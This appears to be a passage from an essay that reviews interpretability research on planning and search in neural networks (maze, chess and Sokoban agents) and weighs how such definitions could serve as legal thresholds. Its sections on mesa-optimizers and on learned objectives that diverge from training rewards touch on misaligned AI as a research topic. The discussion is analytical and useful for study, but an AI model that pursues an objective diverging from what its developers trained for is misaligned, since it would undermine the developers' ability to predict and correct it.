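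Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a mathematical reason to take the second possibility seriously. They call a policy planning-invariant if it takes the same action whether its goal is a distant place or a waypoint on the best route there. Breaking the journey into stages wouldn't help such a policy, so it gets the benefit of planning without the usual planning mechanisms. They prove that a policy can have this property if it always takes the action that leaves the shortest distance to the goal and the distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that going through a third place is never shorter than going directly.

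Suppose such a policy acts optimally for every pair of places less than 3 metres apart. For a goal up to 6 metres away, there is a waypoint about halfway that the policy already acts optimally to reach. It takes the same action for the goal, so it acts optimally for the goal too. Repeating the argument extends the range to 12 metres, then 24, until it covers the whole space. The proof requires optimal behaviour over short distances everywhere, which a real network will only approximate. Still, it shows that a policy can reach goals far beyond those in its training by reading off distances. The policy scores every available action, so whether this counts as search depends on the same question as for the classifier with 1,000 labels.

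In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze, using only starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested it on more distant goals. Networks with 4 layers reached only the easiest goals, 4 units away. Networks with 16 layers had moderate success, and those with 64 sometimes reached the hardest goals. None had a built-in planner. In a related maze, they also plotted the networks' scores for how promising each position was. The 4-layer network's scores followed straight-line distance to the goal, even through a wall, while the 64-layer network's scores followed distance along the corridors. The deeper network had apparently learned to estimate distances better. That may be enough to explain its results, though the paper didn't test whether it also compared routes.

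The choice of goals can change a score from near-perfect to zero. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, trained agents to carry boxes from one quarter of a 6-by-6 board to a neighbouring quarter, then asked them to carry the boxes to the diagonally opposite one. An agent trained with DQN, a standard method, succeeded almost every time with one box but never with four. Many of the failures occurred because the agent put down one box too early, creating an arrangement it had never seen in training. Only the goal had been changed, but pursuing it took the agent into unfamiliar states, so even a careful test can't fully separate the effect of a new goal from the effect of unfamiliar states.

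Low scores are also ambiguous because a system may search very well for one fixed goal but have no way of accepting another. For example, researchers have found a form of search in the Sokoban-playing network, but *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) notes that the puzzle makes retargeting infeasible.

### Redirecting a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to change a trained network's goal by modifying its internals. Other researchers had trained the network, which has 3.5 million weights, to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

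The researchers first asked what determined the network's choice of route. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese, which still mattered after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. An ideal route planner would generally consider only the number of steps, so the network's behavior looks more like a rule of thumb.

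They then looked at a 128-channel layer about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. They identified by eye 11 channels whose activations were high where the cheese was, then replaced those channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the junction in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

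Finally, they set a single activation, out of 32,768 in that layer, to a high value at a chosen position. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading directly to it. In 13-by-13 mazes this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures describe individual moves, not how often the network reached the target. If every move had a probability of 0.695, the network would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 3% of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. Placing real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other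 ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goals are retargetable, and they have good causal evidence for this in the case of the cheese. But editing the activations may change what the network detects rather than its goal. When they subtracted the activations associated with the cheese, the network often behaved as if someone had hidden the cheese. If an edit makes the network respond as if the cheese were in a new place, the goal is still to go to the cheese. The experiment also doesn't show that the network searches, since a network that just moves towards high activations in the cheese-related channels would respond in much the same way.

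Later work has found that the method doesn't carry over easily. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, describes a smaller network trained on a game with three keys and a gem. The same channels were active at different levels depending on the target, and no channel was reserved for any one target. In a test maze with no locks, the network went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer sent it to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. It was hard to predict which number would produce which target, and the edits pushed activations outside their normal range. The experiments used one game and mostly one saved version of the network.

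The 2025 study of a toy agent had even less success with activations. The agent, a transformer with about 5 million weights, played Craftax, a 2D game similar to Minecraft. Probes trained on its activations could predict which item it would gather next, but so could probes trained on its raw input, and steering the agent with the probes' directions didn't change what it pursued. Editing the weights worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for hunting cows, and moved the most-changed weights back into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to match the retrained copy. The researcher interprets these weights as "reflexes" tied to particular goals and found no sign of long-range reasoning that could serve arbitrary goals.

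### Do all instruction-following models pass?

A language model that follows instructions will translate a letter, summarise it or turn it into a poem, depending on the prompt. If the class consists of everyday requests like these, almost any competent assistant will score highly, because its developers trained it to follow varied instructions. A legal threshold based on this version of the test would cover nearly every chatbot on the market, whether or not it searches internally.

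With harder goals, the result depends on the model and the task. When Arghal and colleagues swapped the start and the goal in their grids, GPT-OSS-20B's performance didn't differ significantly on any measure, though the swap changes the starting point as well as the goal. The model also succeeded every time it had to fetch a key and open a door on the way. But its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and more obstructed, so an inspector could make it pass or fail by choosing the grid size. The model also wrote out its reasoning before each move, and any comparison of routes may have happened in that text. These results come from one model, so they can't show that every language model would pass.

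### Finding the goal before changing it

An inspector must locate a goal representation before editing it. Wentworth's proposal likewise begins by identifying the search process and the concept to aim it at. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) separates finding where a network stores its goal from working out what to write there. Its author trained a small agent to alternate between collecting blue keys and purple keys. After some initial training, the agent could switch between the two much faster than it had first learned either, which suggests that some part of the network served both goals. The author hadn't yet located that part.

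If an edit fails, the network may have no goal representation, or the inspector may have looked in the wrong place. A rule that counted a failed edit as a pass would reward developers whose networks are hard to interpret. The result would also depend on the tools available, as it does for "explicitly represented" in the mesa-optimizer definition.

Retraining avoids the need to find the goal first. An inspector could train the network on a new goal and report how many weights had to change, as in the Craftax study. But retraining can add abilities as well as redirect existing ones, and no obvious number of changed weights separates redirecting a system from building a new one, so a low number is poor evidence of search. In that study, changing as little as 0.01% to 1% of the weights was enough, yet the researcher didn't think the agent planned ahead.

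### The thermostat's dial

A thermostat has a goal input, because turning the dial changes the temperature it maintains. Suppose the dial has 16 settings, from 10 to 25 °C, and the heating can reach all of them on a cold day. The thermostat then achieves all 16 goals and scores 100%, the same as the warehouse planner.

| Program | What the user can change | Result with that change | Does it search? |
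|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The set point | Passes for any temperature the heating can reach | No |
| Spam filter | At most, the cut-off | Fails if the new goal is to find invoices; may pass if it is to lose less real mail | No |
| Hand-written chess program | Nothing | Fails for any goal other than winning | Yes |

The chess program fails the test if the inspector may use only its ordinary inputs, because its goal is in the evaluation function, which a player can't alter. It may pass if the inspector can edit its code. A programmer could replace Shannon's piece values with a count of White's pawns, and the same minimax search would then look for moves that keep as many pawns as possible. For a neural network, the equivalent of editing the code is the internal version of the test, in which the inspector has to find the goal first.

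A rule could exclude the thermostat by requiring goals that take several different actions in sequence, such as driving around shelves to an unfamiliar bay. Turning the heating on and off wouldn't qualify. The goal-conditioned policy would still pass, and the inspector still wouldn't know whether it had compared any routes.

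## Lookahead in chess networks

A network passes the lookahead test if its activations represent future moves or states and those representations affect its present choice. Researchers can check the first condition with a probe and the second with a causal intervention. They can apply the test without deciding whether a system like the warehouse policy compares routes.

Shannon's chess program meets the definition of looking ahead, while a spam filter and an ordinary thermostat do not. But a thermostat that predicts a cold bedroom at 7 a.m. and starts the heating at 6 would meet it. A rule restricting every system that looks ahead would therefore cover some household heating controls.

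Jenner and colleagues applied the test to the policy network of Leela Chess Zero (Leela), which has 15 layers and 109 million weights. A slightly smaller version, playing without the engine's external search, has earned ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far higher than most amateurs' ratings.

### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues needed positions where heuristics would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line of play for both sides. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the player solving the puzzle makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

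A much weaker network, with 390,000 weights, helped filter the puzzles. A puzzle stayed in the set only if the weaker network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, which kept the line close to forced. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

The weaker network is an imperfect proxy for heuristics here, because a much larger set of heuristics might solve a puzzle that a network with 390,000 weights cannot.

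### Swapping activations between similar positions

Leela has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. It computes a move's final score from only two of these lists, those for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store a future move in the lists for that move's two squares. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, the activations at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

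To test this, the researchers made an altered copy of each position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. From the few hundred such changes possible in a typical position, they kept those that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but barely affected the weaker network's evaluation of it, and picked the one that changed the weaker network's output least. The chosen change therefore spoiled the winning move for a reason that the weaker network mostly failed to detect. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered copy.

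The effects are measured in log odds, which for a move with probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). Replacing the activations at the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the winning move's log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The first move's landing square and the altered square also had large effects, as expected. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which takes 50% down to 37%.

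### From the third move back to the first

Attention layers consist of heads, each of which copies information between squares in its own way. When the researchers swapped the output of one head at a time, one of Leela's 360 heads had a much larger effect than any other. This head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, and one of them controls how much information passes from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that weight to zero lowered the winning move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

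Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. Jenner and colleagues tested these heads in puzzles whose best line continued beyond the third move. If the third move was a rook move, for example, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of its landing square, so that the network couldn't register what a rook there would attack. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. This is the study's most direct sign that Leela works through consequences rather than storing a likely next move.

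For the other half of the test, the probe used the first move's landing square and the activations after layer 12 to predict the third move's landing square, with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so most of the accuracy depended on what Leela had learned in training.

Together, these results are strong evidence that Leela passes the lookahead test on the selected puzzles. They do not show that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the recorded best line and did not test whether the network compares it with other lines.

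The selection also limits how far the results generalise. The researchers wanted positions that favour lookahead and kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so the 92% is weak evidence about ordinary games. The filter also turned out to favour sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece just offered. The effects were generally weaker in the other 17%, where zeroing the single attention number had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095.

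### Up to seven moves ahead

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves. A seven-move sequence consists of four moves by the solver and three replies by the opponent. Probes decoded the fifth move less accurately than the third, and they decoded the seventh only slightly better than probes on a network with random weights. Swapping activations at the seventh move's landing square had a small effect, and Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

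How far Leela looks ahead also depends on the kind of position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The fifth move's square mattered a great deal when the opponent's fourth move captured on the square of the solver's third move, but hardly mattered when the fifth move was a recapture on the fourth move's square. The importance of the third move's square followed the same order across puzzle types. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found also carried information back from the fifth move, and in some puzzles from the seventh. It was most active when checkmate was near. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network reuses one general mechanism at different distances.

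Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The lookahead test doesn't require that distinction, since a network passes if it recognises a familiar attack, represents the mating move that usually follows, and uses that representation to choose its move. But the distinction matters a lot to a legislator who wants to exempt heuristics, because some systems that pass may have got their "future moves" from pattern recognition.

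Networks very unlike Leela may also represent future moves. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an image generator that plays chess by drawing its move on a picture of the board. Simple probes could read the opponent's reply and the follow-up move from its activations, although it was trained to produce only the current move. The researchers excluded the squares of earlier moves so that a probe couldn't succeed just by finding the mark the model was drawing. Without an intervention, though, this result meets only the first condition of the test.

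### One line or several

To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz looked for puzzles where it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Both moves needed a fairly predictable continuation, and the relevant squares all had to be different. These and other conditions reduced more than 4 million puzzles to 609. When Cruz swapped the activations at the *third* move's square in one line, the odds of the *first* move in the other line often rose. Cruz concludes that the network considers several sequences of moves.

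The experiment suggests that Leela represents two lines and that both affect its output, but it is weaker evidence that the network compares them. Leela's move probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering one move's score raises the probability of the others. The rival move would therefore gain probability even if the network assessed each line separately and compared them only when converting scores to probabilities. Cruz also found that the main lookahead head handled the two lines separately. The samples were small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group.

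Scoring candidates separately doesn't rule out search, though, since the van program also scores its routes independently. Unlike the photograph classifier's scores, Leela's score for a first move depends partly on information about a later step, the third move. On that reading, Leela performs a very small search over two candidates in some of these positions.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network by splitting its activations into thousands of features, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". For each of the network's two most probable moves, they listed the 100 features with the most influence on its probability. On average, only 7% of the features on either list appeared on both. Deleting a feature tended to affect other features for the same move more than features for the other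 move. They describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves.

The small overlap between the lists fits a network that evaluates several candidate moves at once, but it would also fit one without any lookahead. Each move's score depends on the squares where it starts and ends, so rules of thumb about different parts of the board would also produce lists with little in common. The overlap roughly doubled, to 14%, when both moves started from the same square, which is consistent with this second explanation.

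### Correct moves that the network doesn't play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined what Leela would play if its computation stopped early, by deleting the contributions of all layers after a chosen point and reading the resulting move probabilities. In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at some middle layer but not in the final output. Using nearly the same filter as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

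A middle layer might find the right move by chance, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the lookahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 86% of the forgotten puzzles they could test, swapping activations at the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of the same swaps at random squares. They count lookahead as present in these cases.

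To test whether the middle layers needed the lookahead, the researchers took the puzzles where lookahead was present and the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer. They cut the single connection from the third move's square to the first's. The winning move lost its top rank in 30% of cases, compared with 10% when they cut all the other connections in the same head. The 30% is a lower bound because the same information can travel by other routes. Cutting a second head's connection as well raised the figure to 44%.

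Sandmann and colleagues think a learned preference for safe play overrides the winning move. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. To test this explanation, they shifted the activations just before the last layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. This is good causal evidence, but part of the gain may come simply from pushing the network towards attacking moves, which puzzles tend to reward. With the same shift on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network also solved 34% of those that no layer had got right, where there was no correct answer to override.

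The last layer improves the network's play overall, raising Leela's rating in the researchers' tournament from about 1,670 to 2,270. The preference for safety is probably sensible in most games and wrong in some rare positions. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which tries to improve a related chess network, instead cites the override as a sign that imitating a search is poor training for playing without one, though it notes that the finding came from a smaller network than its own. Sandmann and colleagues have evidence against that explanation. They ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that generates Leela's training data, and it gave the winning move 93% of its visits on average, so the training target would have been right. They also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks.

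Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in the newer network. In one position, the network gave a probability of 29% to a queen move that checkmates immediately and 36% to a pawn capture. Deleting a feature that registers one of White's pawns, which plays no part in the mate, raised the queen move's probability to 91%.

These cases show that the lookahead test is ambiguous, because the "choice" in "affect the present choice" can mean either the move probabilities or the move played. In one forgotten puzzle, cutting the connection from the third move's square lowered the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, but Leela would not have played that move with or without the connection. The network therefore passes the test on this puzzle only if "choice" means the probabilities.

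A developer would favour the second reading, under which overridden lookahead doesn't count. A safety regulator has some reason to prefer the first, which does count it, because the steering experiment shows that a small intervention can make the network output an overridden answer. An even broader definition, counting any readable future move whether or not it affects the probabilities, would again include leftover activations that do nothing.

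### Four quantities in one definition

The experiments on Leela measure at least four different things, and a network can score high on one and low on another.

| Quantity | What the studies found in Leela | What a rule would have to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | The third move is easy to read; the seventh is barely readable | What counts as one move, and how far a probe must beat its baseline |
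| Number of lines | Two, in about 600 selected puzzles | Whether separately scored lines count as compared |
| Causal weight | An average drop of 1.88 in log odds from changing one square | Whether the probability or the chosen move has to change |
| Frequency | Present in 86% of the forgotten puzzles tested | The population of positions to sample |

Any of the four could be used to set a threshold. Depth seems closest to what Cohen and colleagues want to restrict, which is planning over a long time horizon. But seven chess moves may take seconds, while a single step in a business plan may take a year. Depth also doesn't measure how many alternatives a network compares. Under a five-move limit, a network could compare twenty options three moves ahead but could not follow one forced line for seven moves.

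A threshold on the number of lines would come closest to separating search from simple lookahead, but this criterion has the least evidence. A threshold of two would also include the van program.

Causal weight is easier to measure, but its size depends on how researchers alter the positions. Jenner and colleagues chose alterations that ruin Leela's preferred move, which makes large effects more likely. Random alterations would probably produce a smaller average effect in the same network.

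Frequency matters if a rule is meant to exempt networks that look ahead only occasionally, and none of these studies measured how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. Suppose lookahead changes the chosen move in 30% of hard puzzles and 1% of ordinary positions. Under a 10% threshold, a developer could get Leela exempted by testing it on ordinary positions, and a regulator could get the opposite verdict by testing it on hard puzzles.

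The procedure is fairly repeatable and takes fairly little computing. Sandmann and colleagues got similar results on solved puzzles, although they built on the original code. Jenner and colleagues needed about a day of computing on a fast graphics processor, and Cruz needed two days on a consumer graphics card. However, Jenner and colleagues give the weaker network's cut-offs as 10% for the solver's moves and 50% for the reply, while Cruz, describing the same puzzle set, gives 5% for the first move and 70% for the reply, so a statute or contract would have to specify these numbers.

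The procedure would be much harder to apply outside chess. The researchers had millions of puzzles with known best lines, a weaker network to screen out easy ones, and a network that stores information square by square. Someone inspecting a hospital's scheduling network would have no recorded best sequence of decisions to probe for and no obvious place in the activations to look.

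## Planning in networks that play Sokoban

Most of the chess evidence follows one recorded line of play, but in the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers can read a network's whole plan, watch it change before the first move, and trace much of the calculation behind it to individual weights. Sokoban is therefore a good test of whether researchers can apply the definitions clearly when they know a lot about a network's internals.

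### The game and the network

The player has to push four boxes onto four targets, one square at a time. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable. A rule of thumb such as pushing each box towards the nearest target often fails for this reason.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning on up to 900,000 levels. The reward was +10 for finishing a level, +1 for putting a box on a target and −1 for taking one off, with a small penalty for every step. The training was called model-free because the researchers supplied no world model and no component designed for planning. Their most reliable design has three layers, each with a grid of activations that matches the squares of the level. The network runs through the layers three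 times before each move and keeps its activations for the next move, so it can continue an unfinished calculation. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set.

Guez and colleagues looked for three signs of planning in a system's behaviour, because they didn't want a definition that depends on its inner workings. A planner should cope with new layouts, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to compute. A system with a large set of good heuristics might also show the first two signs, so the third is the most informative.

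### Extra thinking time

Researchers test for the third sign by replacing the player's first few moves in a level with ones that do nothing, so the network keeps computing on the same picture. Guez and colleagues found that up to ten of these idle steps improved results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network without grid-shaped layers didn't improve.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and found that six idle steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, with a slight decline beyond 16 steps. They probably mean percentage points, because elsewhere they measure the effect by subtracting one success rate from another. Their network solved 76.6% of medium levels without extra time, so six idle steps would bring it to about 81%.

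The network also sometimes delays on its own by walking in a circle early in a level, touching no box, even though each step reduces its reward. Making it idle for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles, which suggests that most of them serve to give the network more time to compute.

The idle-step test doesn't require reading any activations. But a gain shows only that further rounds of computation improve the answer, as they also do when gradient descent fits a line. The test can also miss planning. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a second network that starts afresh at every move and so can't use idle steps, yet a probe could read its future box pushes about as well as the first network's.

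### Three conditions for planning

Bush and colleagues instead looked for evidence inside the network. They tested a network of the same design, trained for 250 million steps, against each of their three conditions: forming plans, evaluating them, and choosing actions influenced by those plans.

To find plans, they trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never". The researchers could label the correct answers only after watching the rest of the game. The smallest probes used only the 32 activations for one square in one layer and had 160 weights, so they could do little computation of their own. They did far better than matching probes trained on the raw input, and adding the eight neighbouring squares helped very little.

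Taufeeque and colleagues report F1 scores, which penalise both missed moves and false alarms, for similar probes on hard levels. The score was 86.4% for box pushes and 72.3% for the player's own moves, and the probe could predict box pushes 50 steps ahead with about 90% accuracy. This is strong evidence that the network represents long sequences of future moves.

The evidence for evaluation is weaker. Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the grid and watched them change. In one hand-made level, the arrows first show a box going down a corridor, the shortest way to a target. But the box would then block the corridor, and the player couldn't get behind it to push it along. Over the next few rounds of computation, the arrows change to a longer route that works. In other examples, two boxes swap targets, or a route grows from both ends at once.

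Bush and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative, and they selected the examples. They also measured the probes' F1 score over the 15 extra rounds of computation that the network gets from five idle steps, and found that it rises. However, the score measures how well the plan matches what the player later does, so it would rise whenever the network settled on a plan, whether or not it had compared that plan with any alternative.

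To test whether the activations influence the network's choice of route, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They edited the activations to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to point the player or box towards the long route. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route.

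| What the researchers redirected | Success with the probes' directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The player's route | 90.1% to 98.8%, depending on the layer | 27.8% to 33.7% |
| A box's route | 56.2% to 80.6% | 4.1% to 31.5% |

Random edits may succeed fairly often because anything that disturbs the short route can leave only the long one. The gap is still large, especially for boxes in the last layer, where the rates were 80.6% and 4.1%.

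Editing the player's route gave near-perfect control on the hand-made levels but rarely worked on ordinary hard levels. There, Taufeeque and colleagues used a more precise edit on about 24,000 cases and changed the player's direction as intended only 7.1% of the time. They redirected boxes in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% counting success with any of the three alternative directions. Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box somewhere it could never leave. The network seems to work out the player's moves mainly from the box routes, so editing the player's route has little effect when the boxes require something else.

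Bush and colleagues also examined snapshots from the first 50 million steps of training. The plans became easier to read at about the time the network began to benefit from idle steps. This fits their account, but many abilities improve early in training, so the correlation adds only a little support.

### How a route spreads across the grid

A later project worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, describes its main parts. The network's activations form 96 channels, each a grid covering the whole level. Some are path channels, which store future moves. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will get pushed right. Some path channels hold roughly the next ten moves and others hold later ones, so a plan can use the same square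 twice in different directions.

The network builds routes with kernels, small blocks of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. Each square's new activation depends on the old activations of its neighbours. Suppose a box is on square 1 of an empty corridor and a target is on square 7, so the box has to move right from each of squares 1 to 6. One set of kernels detects the box and the target and marks squares 1 and 6. Extension kernels then lengthen the route from both ends, adding squares 2 and 5 and then 3 and 4, where the two halves meet. This example simplifies what the network does, but it shows how a complete route can emerge from steps that each use only a few neighbouring squares.

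Other kernels let a route turn, but they are weaker than the ones that extend it straight, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight. The extension kernels work as a partial world model because they encode where a box ends up after a push. Negative contributions at walls and targets stop routes from growing past them.

These negative values also remove bad routes. In one large level, a route growing backward from a target reaches a junction, continues straight on, turns, and runs into a wall. The activation at the wall becomes strongly negative, and the extension kernels carry this value back along the route to the junction. The failed branch fades, and the other branch grows until it joins the route coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network drew a route through the wall.

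The researchers repeated this kind of edit at places in 512 levels where a route had faded next to a negative value. Making the value positive kept the route from fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels for later moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for the next few moves. They expected a lower figure for the near-term channels because negative values have other functions there. This experiment is better evidence of evaluation than the drawings of arrows because it identifies a signal that rejects a route and shows what happens without that signal.

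Channels for different directions also suppress each other at the same square, so only the strongest stays active. On a hand-made level with two equally good routes, both began with similar activations, and within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers deleted the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

Other channels then select the player's next move from the winning route. After the player moves, the new picture of the level cancels the completed part of the route.

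### Removing the path channels

To test how much the network depends on these channels, the researchers replaced the activations in one group at a time with values stored from a single step. This should remove whatever the group had built up earlier. They then measured how much the success rate on medium levels fell.

| Channels replaced | Reported drop | Success rate left if the drop is relative | Success rate left if it is in percentage points |
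|---|---|---|---|
| 59 path channels | 57.6% | About 32% | About 19% |
| 37 other channels | 10.5% | About 69% | About 66% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% | About 45% | About 35% |

The last two columns assume that the network originally solved 76.6% of levels. The drops are probably relative to that rate, because the researchers report a 100% drop for another experiment in which the network solved no levels. Measured in percentage points, that drop would be only 76.6.

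The random group controls for the fact that path channels outnumber the others. With 37 channels in each group, replacing path channels still did about four times as much damage. Either reading of the drop supports the conclusion that plans are mostly stored in these channels, though anyone setting a legal limit on such a drop would have to specify which reading applies.

The channels' labels are less certain than the effects of damaging the network. Predictions of each channel's activations from the objects on the board and the future moves had an average correlation of 66% for box channels and 48% for channels that combine several directions, but also 40% for channels with no label. Four more networks trained from different random starting weights also developed path channels and similar extension kernels.

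### Where the objective is

The slides call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer". Training produced its route-building process, so the main doubt is whether the network represents an objective function and uses it to evaluate plans.

In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk on the project's early work, Garriga-Alonso (2023) described the project as "empirically testing mesa-optimizers". He started with a simple picture of such an objective, expecting the network to contain candidate plans with evaluations attached, which probes could detect.

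The team's first attempt to find these evaluations failed. The network has a separate output that estimates future reward, which the training algorithm uses. Probes could recover this estimate almost perfectly from the activations for the whole grid, but Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the probes were only counting the squares the player would step on. The team found no separate values for competing plans, so in 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value.

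The later work found the evaluation elsewhere, in the strength of a route's activations, which serves as the route's score. Competition between directions then determines the choice. The slides call this "sort of a value function". The score is spread along the route, in the same activations that store the moves, whereas an ordinary objective function rates a complete plan with a single number.

An artificial test shows that this score favours the route that connects first. The researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. Routes normally start from nothing and grow at a steady speed, so the shortest usually connects first.

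The training reward penalizes every step, but the route scores don't include length. This is a small, harmless example of the gap between training and learned objectives that worried Hubinger and colleagues, though it appeared only after the researchers set the activations by hand. One could reasonably describe the learned objective as connecting boxes to targets quickly. That objective is implicit in the kernels that start, extend and stop routes, so whether it counts as "explicitly represented" depends on how strictly one reads that phrase.

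### Local rules as search

A few rules spreading activations between neighbouring squares are not too simple to be search, since textbook search algorithms can work in much the same way. Breadth-first search, for example, can find the shortest way through a maze by looking only at neighbouring squares. It marks the squares one step from the start, then those two steps away, and so on until it reaches the exit.

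It matters more whether the network has several candidates, scores them, and chooses by the scores. On the level with two equal routes, it does all three. At the junction, it follows one branch and switches to another if the first fails, which is also a common way to search. Unlike the scores in the photograph classifier with 1,000 labels, its scores also reflect consequences, since a route loses strength when it would push a box into a wall.

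The process also relies heavily on heuristics. It favours straight lines, and a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the route it selects, even when the change shouldn't matter. The number of idle steps needed to solve a level is only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine. In one level, the network keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target until time runs out.

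The evidence is stronger for search over routes for individual boxes than for search over complete solutions. The researchers can't yet explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, which matters because much of a level's difficulty lies in the order of the pushes. The 2024 finding against search and the later description of a mesa-optimizer conflict less than they first appear to, because the earlier work looked for whole plans with values attached, while the later work found competition between pieces of routes.

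| Definition | Evidence from the Sokoban network | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning by behavioural signs | Solves new levels and improves with idle steps | Yes |
| Lookahead | Probes read future box pushes, and editing them changes the moves | Yes |
| Planning under the three conditions | Plans and their influence are measured; negative values reject blocked routes | Yes, with evaluation the least certain part |
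| Search | Routes compete by strength | Yes for single-box routes; unproven for whole solutions |
| Mesa-optimizer | Training produced the search, but the objective is implicit in the kernels | Only on a broad reading of "explicitly represented" |
| Retargetable search | Edits change the route but leave the goal the same | Not shown |

A rule restricting any network that plans would therefore cover a Sokoban-playing network with about 1.3 million weights, roughly a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small, an early language model. The rule would be too broad, even though this network probably does plan.

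### Beyond a small grid

Sokoban made the network much easier to examine. The whole level is visible, every move has a predictable result, and the same rules apply on every square. The network's activations line up with the grid, so the researchers knew where to look for each part of a plan. They also knew what to look for, because a Sokoban solution is mostly a list of box pushes.

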